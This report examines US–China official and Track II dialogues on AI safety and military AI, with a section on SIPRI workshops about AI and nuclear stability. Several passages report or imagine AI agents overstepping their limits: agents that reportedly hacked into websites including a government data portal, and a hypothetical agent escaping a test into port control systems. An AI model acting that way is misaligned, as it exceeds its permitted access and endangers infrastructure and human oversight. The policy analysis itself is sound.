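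Xi's remark in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control, also reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), gives that claim little support. The title of a report by Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, suggests that Xi had used the same phrase in Washington two months earlier. China's summary of those September talks was about jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, which is mainly a civilian concern. Xi may have been repeating a familiar phrase in Shenzhen, which Bessent then described in military terms.

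By then the governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to a United Daily News report from about a week before that date. The two teams had reportedly held several meetings, some online, to settle the agenda and participants. The report shows that the round was planned, but not that it took place or achieved anything. The only firm evidence for the incident channel is the September agreement to create it and Bessent's description in November. The presidents expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

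### Did the experts' ideas reach the official agenda?

The experts had written about misuse by non-state actors, crisis hotlines and comparing testing methods before the two governments announced anything on these subjects. On 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao Qian of CISS called for technical exchanges on safety evaluation and, in the words of AI Safety China's summary, "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents". The September text contained a promise of a "communication channel for AI-related incidents".

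| Idea | Experts' version | Official version in 2026 | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state misuse | Kyle Chan proposed common limits on dangerous answers from AI models (January 2026) | Bessent spoke of keeping models from non-state actors (May) | Anthropic's announcement of Mythos (April) |
| Incident channel | Kahl (November 2025), Chan (January 2026), Xiao (May) and Qi (June) | Both governments agreed to set one up (September) | Intrusions by AI agents; the Cold War hotline; other Chinese scholars |
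| Exchanges on testing | Kahl, for military AI (2025); Xiao, for AI safety (May 2026) | Bessent expected exchanges on testing models before release (November) | AI companies' own testing; other American analysts |
| Grading risks | Sisson, Kahl and Sun (2025) | A possible topic for November, according to a Chinese commentator | Any official who had to define an "incident" |

The experts' proposals came first in every row of the table, so the officials could have drawn on them. But the matches are looser than they appear in the table. Chan's limits concerned what models tell their users, whereas Bessent wanted to keep the models themselves out of the wrong hands, an aim that is hard to reconcile with China's many open-weight models. The two governments could also have thought of an emergency channel on their own, since both are nuclear powers and they have set up a hotline before.

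Chinese officials are more likely than American ones to have drawn on the dialogue. CISS reports to its government, and Xiao's wording is close to the September text. But two days after Xiao's list appeared, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University published a similar one that included incident reporting, early warning and crisis communication. Such proposals were evidently common among Chinese specialists by then, so an official could have picked them up from any of those specialists without having heard of the Brookings dialogue.

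One published account does put the experts and the negotiators close together. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, discussed the November agenda in early October (玉渊谭天, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Its writer had spoken to core participants in a US–China Track II dialogue, a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and people involved in the Chinese negotiations. The writer described three practical directions for the talks:

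- common standards for classifying and grading AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report
- a broader framework in which China takes full part and more countries are heard

Grading risks is very close to what the experts had been doing since 2025, but the article does not say which interviewee supplied which direction. The only remark it attributes to the Chinese negotiators is that time had been very short in September, so the two countries would take up specific questions in November. The experts may have told the writer what they hoped the governments would discuss.

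It is harder to see who could have carried the ideas on the American side. Kahl served in Biden's Pentagon, and Trump gave the talks to the Treasury. Bessent said the rapid improvement of the leading companies' models had influenced his thinking. He spoke about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the news that an AI could find unknown holes in widely used software would have been enough to make a treasury secretary worry about criminals, even without reading an essay. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, also pointed to Mythos in an essay that month, so the announcement had made an impression in both capitals.

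The agenda then grew, and by September Bessent was talking about protocols for uncontrollable autonomous agents, as well as for cyber and biological capabilities that might reach non-state actors (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The experts had discussed loss of control in Dubai the previous November, but OpenAI's admission that its own agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, gave officials a more vivid reason to take the subject up. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, linked the problem to a hotline. If such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

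The case that the experts influenced the choice of subjects is weak, because Mythos and the agents' intrusions explain that choice better. The experts might have had more effect on the details, since officials in a hurry tend to use whatever good material is available, and people who have spent years on definitions have plenty of it. If the channel used something as distinctive as Qi's short list of facts about an anomaly, or Dong's agreed delay before responding to a suspected fake, coincidence would be a poor explanation. The governments' one-sentence description in September contains nothing so specific.

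Hass's advice about preparation raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. He asked in July for aligned agendas, and by November the two teams were working through the agenda together in advance, but any competent diplomat would have drawn that lesson from the Geneva talks.

### Should military AI be on the agenda?

The experts originally discussed war, but the official talks of 2026 have mostly covered other subjects. Specialists disagree about whether that is a mistake.

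MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the talks narrow and technical. They suggest starting with a few risks that both sides can treat as engineering problems: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Officials would compare how they test for these risks and what they do about them. Each country would adopt safeguards because it found them useful, not as part of a bargain. Red lines might come later, once the two sides trusted each other more. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin article on what the dialogue should discuss next, Gilad Abiri also focuses on civilian developers. He thinks the governments should turn to what developers must do before they release a system.

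An agenda like this would leave military AI to Track II for now. Xiao defended such a division in 2025 because the governments might not be ready to discuss the subject. Another reason is that Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the official talks, are economic officials and could not make promises about how a navy sets up its drones.

Others want the governments to go further. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, thinks the talks could create a crisis mechanism with red lines that cover military escalation by autonomous systems, cyber operations and biosecurity. Sun Chenghao wants the governments to build on the nuclear statement with more detailed controls and work on civilian risks at the same time. Cai wants to keep her list short but includes red lines for AI in nuclear command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without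 clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

Even if the dialogue had a purely civilian agenda, its incident channel would need defence officials at both ends. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and got into the control system of a port in eastern China that the navy also uses, the Chinese military would see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide whether it was the start of an attack. A message from the US Treasury that a company had lost control of its software would help only if the Pentagon could confirm that it had no operation of its own under way, and if someone in the Chinese armed forces received the message in time.

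That is an argument for connecting the militaries to the channel, a much smaller step than negotiating limits on their weapons. The governments could take it while leaving the definition of an autonomous weapon to the experts, who have more time and less to lose. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is accurate, though, the presidents have already gone further and made a promise about war without settling what the promise means.

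Trade may prove a bigger obstacle than weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander want chip controls kept separate from the AI talks, because China would suspect that any safety proposal was another way to hold back its industry. The two governments have instead made the talks part of the mechanism they use for trade disputes. This gives the dialogue senior officials to chair it and a regular place to meet, both of which the Geneva talks lacked. It also ties the dialogue to a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

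## Other unofficial channels with China

Two organisations in Geneva have convened most of the other known talks with China on military AI. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), which mediates in armed conflicts, has worked with American, Chinese and European experts and has published a draft code of conduct. INHR, a smaller group, has published a list of testing practices. Its founding president, Eric Richardson, is a lawyer and former US diplomat who leads its AI work, according to the think tank ICAS's profile *Eric Richardson*. At least one participant has described a crisis exercise in some detail.

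### A draft code of conduct

For two years the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) brought together Chinese, American and other experts, in person and online, to see whether they could agree on limits for AI-enabled weapons and related systems. The group included academics and former officials with experience in the military, intelligence, diplomacy, law and weapons design. Some had taken part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. According to HD's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, the organisers wanted participants to set aside public positions and find common ground before AI became so widespread in armed forces that limits would be impractical. John Allen had given the same reason for urgency in 2020.

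In its release notice, *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue claimed only that the experts agreed that "considering restrictions such as those outlined" could make the systems safer and escalation less likely. An expert could agree with this and still reject every restriction in the draft code. Neither government is known to have adopted the code.

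Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined a series of US–China dialogues in about 2020. Its members were then working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The series was probably HD's process, since the subject and the nationalities match. Shanahan told DefenseScoop (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024) that the two sides had been "talking past each other" until both put their definitions in print. For example, the Chinese might say "platform" where the Americans said "system". The Brookings and Tsinghua experts were learning much the same lesson at about the same time.

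### Green-Land and Blue-Land

A former senior US official who took part in the series told DefenseScoop anonymously that the Chinese participants preferred to start from broad principles. The group used case studies and invented scenarios to show that principles alone would not help their militaries in a real incident. One scenario was a tabletop exercise, in which people play the two sides in a crisis and talk through their decisions. The organisers gave the countries names like Green-Land and Blue-Land instead of using the United States and China.

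In the exercise's opening scenario, one country's weapon hit the other's aircraft and killed the pilot. An algorithm had gone wrong, and the first country had to persuade the other that the strike was unintended. The participants soon recognised that when relations were as tense as those between Washington and Beijing, the other country would assume the attack was deliberate. The first country could prove otherwise only if it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency.

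The official did not describe each team's moves, but the setup leaves both sides with difficult choices. Suppose Green-Land fired the weapon. If it apologises and keeps its software secret, the apology looks like a cover story. If it hands over its test records, Blue-Land may learn how to fool the weapon. Blue-Land can retaliate, wait for an investigation it cannot check, or demand that Green-Land stop using the weapon in the meantime.

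In Jacquelyn Schneider's games for the Brookings dialogue, nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. In the Green-Land exercise, the country at fault knew what had happened but could not prove it. A hotline would let that country explain itself sooner, but it would not make the explanation more credible.

The official called the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". This is an American's impression, and DefenseScoop quoted no Chinese participant. But the series did move on to practical questions, which fits the official's account.

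In China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), the American security analyst Richard Weitz also praised simulations of AI-related conflict, calling them "especially valuable". He expected the most productive talks on military AI to take place in Track II groups that concentrated on "practice rather than principles". His article appeared less than a month after DefenseScoop's, in which the official had described moving "from principles to practice". Weitz may have relied on the same account, so his praise is not clearly independent evidence.

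### Testing the weapons

The series then turned to how armed forces should test AI. At one meeting, a Chinese official suggested a 75% safety level. The Americans could not believe that he would accept a 25% risk of an accident, and he asked whether that would mean one dead American. The former US official thought he might have been joking. The percentage means little until someone says what it measures. A weapon that hits the wrong target with a quarter of its shots is useless, but a 25% chance of one minor fault in twenty years might be excellent.

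In December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion, American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed a white paper with 22 recommended practices, summarised in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). None of the 22 sets an acceptable error rate. The experts recommended that militaries:

- test AI under conditions as close as possible to those in which they will use it
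- test the whole weapon and the people who work with it, as well as the software
- look for new hazards before they use a system in a different setting
- identify possible catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command and control
- publish some of their methods

If Green-Land's engineers had tested their weapon only over land, and the accident happened over the sea, then under these practices they should have looked for new hazards before using it there. Realistic tests are hard to arrange, though. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, which contains a longer version of the practices, notes that militaries have few chances to collect data on enemy targets and may need synthetic data. Good performance on synthetic data may only show that a weapon can handle what its designers expect an enemy to do.

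One practice directly addresses the problem in the exercise. The former official told DefenseScoop that neither government would be likely to let the other lead an investigation into an accident involving its own military. The Americans wanted standards that would let each side trust the other's investigation, and trust the other to keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. The published version recommends only that governments and international agencies "consider establishing" standards for investigating serious incidents and correcting their causes.

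The American team met Pentagon officials before a round of talks in Thailand in May 2024 and planned to meet them again afterwards. Few Track II groups have described their access so specifically, but the meetings are not evidence that the Pentagon changed its testing.

One participant in the Thailand meeting made the bolder claim that AI would probably not have been among the results of the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023 if Track II dialogues had not made officials on both sides comfortable with recommending it. The dialogues may have helped, but there are other explanations. ChatGPT had made AI a major political subject that year, and both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit two weeks earlier.

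DefenseScoop did not name the convener of the series, but the evidence points to INHR. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, helped pay for a session on AI and biological risks that INHR ran with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* identifies DefenseScoop's anonymous official as a participant in talks on that subject that the charity had funded. The official had said that the series would next consider how generative AI and biological design tools might help someone create a chemical or biological weapon. On 12 December 2025, INHR held an event at the UN in Geneva where speakers from China, India and the United States presented recommendations on AI and biology, with input from European and Russian experts (INHR 2025).

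### Chinese and European experts

HD and CISS held four rounds of a separate dialogue between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. CISS calls it the "China–EU" dialogue in its notices, although the participants came from think tanks, universities, technology companies and international organisations. The second round took place on 13 May 2024, the day before the first official US–China talks on AI. According to CISS (2024), Xiao Qian and HD's Neil Davison moderated that round.

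CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the two main scenarios the experts worked through. In the first, military decision-support software misidentified civilian vessels at sea. The experts attributed the danger to poor training data, bias, automated decisions and the lack of standard procedures for communicating between agencies and countries. A navy and a coastguard might each act on the same false identification, for example, and the other country could take this for a coordinated operation.

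The second scenario concerned AI weapons in a land conflict. The experts asked whether the system's designers, its operators, or those who supervised the decision should answer for unintended harm. They also distinguished design standards from policies on use. A standard might require software to show how uncertain it is about a target, while a policy might forbid soldiers to use it in a crowded town. Well-designed software could still cause a disaster if an army had no such policy.

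According to CISS (2024), participants at the third round, in Seoul in September 2024, concluded that AI weapons may change how countries fight but not the basic principles of the laws of war. They called for a human in the loop and stricter standards for identifying targets. The later summary adds that militaries should slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages, though it acknowledges that an emergency may leave little time for human judgment.

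This dialogue produced case discussions and recommendations but no code of conduct. Its organisers have not reported any effect on official policy. They recommended inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers, which the Brookings–Tsinghua organisers had already done.

### Scientists, companies and visitors

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together AI scientists, mostly from China and the West. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines for AI development in a statement that some people from companies also signed. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. These red lines concern loss of control and misuse, so an autonomous weapon that obeyed its operators would not necessarily cross them.

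AI companies have also taken part in unofficial talks. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, had brought American developers together with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. The talks covered the risks of AI in general, and no proposal on military use is known to have come from them.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American group, and its Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund, held the eighth round of their dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025, with former officials, scholars and people from industry. The participants recommended that neither country conduct cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy*, 2025).

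Unlike Fu Ying and John Allen's 2020 essays, which named no off-limits targets, this proposal names two kinds. Both militaries would also give up something by accepting it, since a data centre may support an enemy's weapons as well as its businesses. But the recommendation does not define a cyberattack. A spy who copies a model and leaves the data centre running might not violate it, and neither would a missile strike. The same participants wanted leading AI laboratories and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, "not subject to bilateral pressures", presumably so that a dispute over chips could not interrupt it.

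Prominent individuals have also carried messages. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, discussed the future risks of AI at a roundtable in Beijing in 2019. Fu recalled in *Fu Ying* (Fu, 2025) that she had told them people could keep AI under control if the two countries cooperated, but that the machines would be more likely to gain the upper hand if countries used advanced AI against each other. Kissinger could reach leaders whom few scholars ever meet, but Fu did not mention any decision that followed from the roundtable.

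In April 2026, three American policy researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing, where they spoke at two conferences and met privately with researchers, officials and company representatives. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) says they went to make "the American case" about loss of control over AI. Steven Kelly, a former National Security Council official, presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, of looking for signs of danger from AI before a crisis. Mark Beall, formerly of the Pentagon, drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint, and Karson Elmgren explained technical ways to monitor AI systems.

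The three concluded there was a basis for structured dialogue but did not announce an agreement with any Chinese participant. They also reported that AI was already on the agenda for the Trump–Xi summit in May, so their trip had little to do with that. Elmgren has since put forward a more detailed plan with Godek in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They recommend a standing dialogue that draws on lessons from the two countries' consultations on maritime safety, and argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful.

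### What is safe to discuss

Experts who speak frankly about the risks of AI may teach a rival something useful. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes two versions of this danger. "Proliferation" means spreading knowledge of how to build AI with offensive or dual-use abilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing how advanced a country's AI is when its government wants to keep this secret.

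Work on safety can cause proliferation because many safety techniques also make AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers use people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. This makes the model less likely to misbehave, but also better at doing what its owner, which may be an army, wants. Research into how models work internally seems to have helped developers build models that can process longer texts.

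An expert might disclose capabilities deliberately to build trust, or accidentally when describing a country's investments. If a rival learned that the AI running a power grid was unreliable, it would know what to attack. If it learned that a weapon it feared did not work, it might act more boldly.

Researchers disagree about whether disclosure also makes an AI race more dangerous. It does in one formal model, but in a later model it does so only when a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. Guest and Williams consider national security a much stronger reason for caution.

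They recommend subjects that experts can discuss without revealing much. The table lists some of these subjects, with examples of what the two concerns would rule out.

| Subject | Useful and fairly safe | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How to organise risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave | Unpublished results about what a model can do |
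| Safety techniques | How to detect unusual behaviour or stop AI from seeking power | Techniques that also make a model more capable |
| Accidents and misuse | General ways in which a catastrophe could happen | Weaknesses in systems a country already uses |
| Rules | Lessons from regulation, and red lines for AI development | Secret abilities mentioned to justify a rule |

The paper concerns advanced AI in general, and the choice is harder in military talks. Green-Land could prove its weapon had malfunctioned only by revealing a weakness. The INHR experts largely avoided this problem by agreeing on how to test weapons, without exchanging results. The choice is harder still in biology, because a detailed example of misuse helps people design safeguards but may also help someone who wants to make a pathogen. Experts could more safely discuss how a laboratory should check its customers.

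People in these dialogues take for granted that a rival will spy on them, a possibility Guest and Williams leave aside. The former US official told DefenseScoop that someone at every meeting was surely collecting information, and welcomed it because an intelligence report would reach the Chinese government faster. Founders Pledge also thinks intelligence channels can carry reassurance, but it does not want the dialogues it funds to transfer non-public information. Organisers cannot fully separate reassurance from disclosure, because a participant who reassures the other side about a weapon may have to explain what the weapon cannot do.

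Oxford Martin AIGI's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep those capabilities from non-state actors, while Track II groups discuss subjects such as new approaches to safety. On that view, the Brookings–Tsinghua experts' recent work on non-state misuse covers a subject mainly for governments.

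### Reinforcement or repetition

The channels' participants overlap most on the Chinese side. CISS named six Chinese participants at the Seoul round with HD. Three of them, Xiao Qian, Li Qiang and Qi Haotian, have also contributed to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Xiao also spoke about military AI at an event described in ICRC's *China*. When two dialogues both call for a human in the loop, they may only be reflecting the views of the same people.

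This weakens one argument for having many channels. Founders Pledge suggests that organisers can check what they hear by comparing different dialogues, but this works only if the speakers are independent. If one Chinese scholar tells Americans in Munich and Europeans in Seoul that the Chinese army distrusts autonomous weapons, the organisers of both dialogues are relying on the same source.

The channels do differ in what they add to the Brookings dialogue:

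| Channel | New people | New subject | Reported contact with officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD and CISS | European experts | Misidentified civilian ships | None; organisers want official observers |
| INHR | Indian and Russian experts; other Chinese institutions | Weapons testing and accident investigations | Meetings at the Pentagon |
| AI scientists | Leading researchers | Limits on what AI systems may do | None known |
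| Digital economy dialogue | Chip and telecoms specialists | Cyberattacks on data centres | Recommendations to both governments |
| April 2026 trip | Three American policy researchers | Early signs of loss of control | Private discussions in China |

INHR seems to have added the most on military AI because it brought in different people and worked on a subject that the Brookings experts had covered less thoroughly. The China–Europe dialogue repeated more, but repetition can be useful because a Chinese scholar who hears the same objection from Americans and Europeans cannot dismiss it as American policy. The European channel might also survive if Washington and Beijing stopped their experts from meeting.

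Some of the channels also share a funder. In 2025 Founders Pledge gave INHR $200,000 and gave the Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly works, $140,000 to plan new US–China talks, according to its *2025 Impact Report*. It gave another $50,000 so that Brookings and the Hoover Institution could brief more American officials on their dialogue. The charity has described unofficial diplomacy as a "fragmented landscape" and says it has paid for coordination to prevent duplication. It also supports a forum at the US National Academy of Sciences where organisers of such dialogues meet twice a year, according to its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*.

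Better coordination would save money and the time of a small group of experts, but it would not make influence easier to trace. If Beijing proposed a standard for investigating accidents with AI weapons, INHR's white paper would be a plausible source, because few other dialogues have worked on the subject, whereas a proposal to keep a human in the loop could have come from almost any channel.

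## Unofficial dialogues with Russia, India and Pakistan

Russian, Indian and Pakistani experts discussed AI and nuclear weapons with Americans, Chinese and Europeans at workshops that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held in 2018 and 2019, before the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began. They worried most that a weaker nuclear power might believe its rival's AI could find its hidden missiles and submarines. The workshops produced several proposals that American and Chinese experts made again years later, but the participants never agreed on a common text.

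### The SIPRI workshops

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funded the two-year project. The first workshop, in Stockholm in May 2018, covered Europe and North America. Workshops in Beijing and Colombo then covered East Asia and South Asia, and a final one in New York in May 2019 compared the regions. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) combines the results.

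More than 35 people from 14 countries attended the Stockholm workshop, including academics, military and technical experts, and some government representatives, according to SIPRI. Over 25 people from 11 countries attended the New York workshop and also worked through scenarios there, according to the EastWest Institute's *SIPRI Co-hosts Workshop in New York on the Impact of Emerging Technologies*. Americans, Russians, Chinese, Indians and Pakistanis took part in both. Boulanin and colleagues count the workshops as Track II, although the government representatives bring at least the Stockholm workshop closer to Track 1.5.

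Unlike the Brookings and Tsinghua experts, the participants did not form national delegations, and many came to only one meeting. Some wrote essays under their own names. The final report had a French, an American, a Russian, a Chinese and a Swedish author, but they wrote as SIPRI researchers. So although specialists from rival countries wrote the conclusions together, two national teams might not have accepted them.

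SIPRI also published a volume of essays on each region, under the title *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Fourteen experts contributed to the Euro-Atlantic volume. Topychkanov (2020) brought together eight authors, including himself, for the South Asian volume. Two were Indian and only one was Pakistani, so the volume is weak evidence of what Pakistani experts in general believed.

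The Colombo workshop took place during a crisis between India and Pakistan. On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The workshop opened eleven days later, and on its second day Indian aircraft bombed a target inside Pakistan. Pakistan responded with airstrikes. The two governments kept the conflict from escalating, and neither is reported to have changed the alert status of its nuclear weapons.

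### The fear of losing the power to retaliate

A nuclear power deters attack by convincing its rival that it could still strike back after being hit, so it needs some weapons that would survive a surprise attack. Countries hide these weapons on trucks that move around or on submarines. AI might make hiding them harder, because software can search far more satellite images and sensor recordings than people can, and can guide large numbers of cheap drones over a wide area.

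Suppose a country has 50 nuclear missiles on trucks and believes at least ten must survive an attack to deter its rival (all figures here are invented). If the rival has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each truck, about 25 missiles will survive, and the country can feel fairly safe. If AI raises that chance to 90%, only about five will survive. The country would then need 100 missiles to expect ten to survive.

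Now suppose the rival's software works badly and the true chance is still 50%, but the country's leaders believe it is 90%. They will react as if most of their missiles were about to become useless. They could make this mistake because they cannot inspect the software and the rival may boast about it. A cautious military planner will also prefer to overestimate the threat, since an underestimate could leave the country without a deterrent.

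Boulanin and colleagues describe five ways in which frightened leaders might respond:

- race to build better AI, and perhaps use it before it is safe
- build more nuclear weapons, or new kinds
- adopt a more aggressive doctrine, for example by dropping a promise not to use nuclear weapons first
- keep weapons ready to launch at shorter notice
- automate retaliation, so that it would happen even if the leaders were dead

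Each of these could in turn alarm the rival. If the country in the example sends all its trucks out of their bases during a crisis, it may only be trying to protect them, but the rival may see preparations for an attack. The rival's leaders might also overestimate their own software. If they believe it can find 45 of the 50 trucks when it can find only 25, they may be tempted to strike first and then face five times as much retaliation as they expected.

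Beliefs about a technology can therefore cause trouble before it works, or even exists. One expert at the East Asian workshop feared that retaliation might come so late that it amounted to a "third strike" and would be useless. The expert argued that states facing that prospect would have to respond, and that their alliances might turn into technological blocs.

Sethi (2026), an Indian specialist on nuclear policy, writes that military AI has revived worries about a "splendid first strike", an attack that leaves the victim unable to hit back. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that a threatened state might adopt "launch on warning", firing its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead lands. This would keep the missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but it would leave only minutes to find out whether the warning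 was false.

### Can AI find a submarine?

This fear extends even to missile submarines, which nuclear powers consider the safest place to keep their weapons. At the time of the workshops, some scholars thought swarms of cheap autonomous boats and underwater drones could search so much ocean that submarines would lose this advantage.

Boulanin and colleagues report that naval specialists were extremely sceptical, and the specialists' reasons are sound. Water muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need, and better software cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor. A drone also has to be close enough to a submarine to detect it, which is difficult in a very large ocean. After finding the submarine, the drone must keep up with it, and navies already train their crews to evade pursuers.

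However, a rival may not need to search the whole ocean. A submarine leaving port may have to pass through a narrow strait on the way to its patrol area, where drones could wait and report it. Such detection matters more to countries with only a few submarines, such as China, India, France and Britain. If a navy has four submarines and keeps one at sea, a drone that spots that one has found the country's entire force on patrol. Among experts from these countries, the Chinese showed particularly strong interest in the problem.

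Missiles on trucks may be easier targets than submarines, since satellites and aircraft can photograph roads and shelters. Pakistan relies on moving and concealing its missiles. In the South Asian volume, Saima Aman Sial, a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, argued that AI in India's weapons would make it harder for Pakistan to keep enough of its missiles safe. Pakistan might respond with stronger defences or more mobile launchers. She was worried about India's combination of target-recognition software, accurate cruise missiles, missile defences and a weapon that could destroy Pakistan's military satellites.

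Each technology adds to the effect of the others. In the example above, a rival that destroyed 45 of the 50 missiles would face five in retaliation. Missile defences that could stop four missiles would leave only one of those five, but would have seemed of little use against 25. Sial also recognised that Pakistan might react to what it believed about Indian AI, even if India had not put AI into these weapons, and that secrecy on both sides made such mistakes more likely.

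Indian experts do not necessarily see Pakistan as the target of their country's weapons. India also has to deter China, which worries about the United States. If India buys better surveillance to watch Chinese forces, Pakistan will notice that it also works against Pakistani ones. An understanding between India and Pakistan alone could therefore only partly reduce the fear.

### Where the experts differed

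Together, the final report and the South Asian essays show differences in emphasis, although the report does not formally rank the dangers and usually gives no more than a speaker's nationality.

| Experts | What they stressed | What they doubted or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | Precise conventional weapons that could disable nuclear forces or their command systems | That AI could predict a nuclear attack; that a universal promise not to use nuclear weapons first would help |
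| Chinese | The same conventional threat; the tracking of submarines; cyberattacks | That the United States would deliberately attack China's nuclear forces |
| Indian | China's military AI; faked information; unreliable weapons | That India could depend on today's AI in weapons |
| Pakistani | An Indian first strike helped by better surveillance and missile defence; faked information | That Pakistan would let AI decide to launch |

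Several entries in the table rest on one or two people, so it is a guide to the discussions rather than a survey of opinion. But the pattern fits the retaliation argument, because the worried experts came from the sides that felt weaker in conventional war. Russian and Chinese experts worried about American conventional weapons, and Sial worried about Indian ones.

Indian and Pakistani participants both feared that nuclear powers would differ in how well they could recognise fake videos and other disinformation, and that a single government that believed a fake could start a crisis. Participants disagreed about who would attempt such a deception. A militant group might want a war between India and Pakistan, but some participants in Colombo doubted that terrorists would use AI to start one. A group able to carry out a bombing already has a simpler way to provoke a crisis, as the attack in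 Kashmir had just shown.

The experts also argued about false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a malfunction. Some participants worried that an officer in Petrov's position today would trust software with a better record and report the attack as real. A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert check a warning against several systems before they act. Others answered that a poorer or more frightened state might not build so many checks. Some also worried that if the checks were automated, the people in charge might no longer understand them well enough to notice a fault.

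A second Russian objection concerned software meant to predict a nuclear attack from intelligence reports. No country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so programmers would have to train the software on war games, which contain their own country's assumptions about the enemy. Most participants found it hard to imagine a government launching a first strike on such evidence alone.

In one participant's hypothetical scenario, an American ally without nuclear weapons loses control of an underwater surveillance drone and fails to tell Washington. Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detect the drone but can't identify it, and it could be a submarine or a torpedo. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert. American surveillance detects the change, and the United States raises its own alert, although nobody intends to attack.

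A hotline between Moscow and Washington would not be enough in this case, because the Americans would truthfully deny owning the drone and would not know whose it was until the ally reported the loss. The scenario also shows a limit of dialogues between two countries, since neither the Russian nor the American team could speak for the ally whose drone caused the problem.

Participants thought a similar incident was not yet plausible between India and Pakistan, partly because both countries were only beginning to adopt armed drones. That judgement is now outdated, since the two countries sent large numbers of drones against each other during four days of fighting in May 2025. In *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, Khan (2026) is less concerned about machines starting a war than about AI speeding up weapons, shortening decision times and making attacks easier to deny.

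### The proposed measures

Boulanin and colleagues proposed steps a government could take alone, steps rivals could take together, and limits they might eventually agree on.

Most of the steps a government could take alone concern early warning. A government should not decide to launch on information from a single source. Its warning systems should check each other using different types of sensor and different algorithms trained on different data. If two programs learned to recognise missiles from the same faulty pictures, they would probably make the same mistake, and their agreement would give an officer false confidence. Trained analysts should then verify the result. One expert added that the people who run the warning systems should not also authorise a launch.

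Rivals could also share more information by publishing their policies on military AI, naming an official whom other governments can contact about it, and giving notice of exercises that might look threatening. More ambitiously, they could work together on testing AI and on a way for underwater drones to identify themselves as friendly or hostile. Such identification might have helped in the Murmansk case, but a navy would have to give up some stealth, which is often the reason for using an underwater drone.

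Older nuclear measures would also reduce the danger, whatever happened to AI. The final report called for all nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which only China and India had done. Some participants, notably Russians and Americans, disagreed. The report also called for the United States and Russia to take their weapons off high alert, while noting that this was unrealistic at the time.

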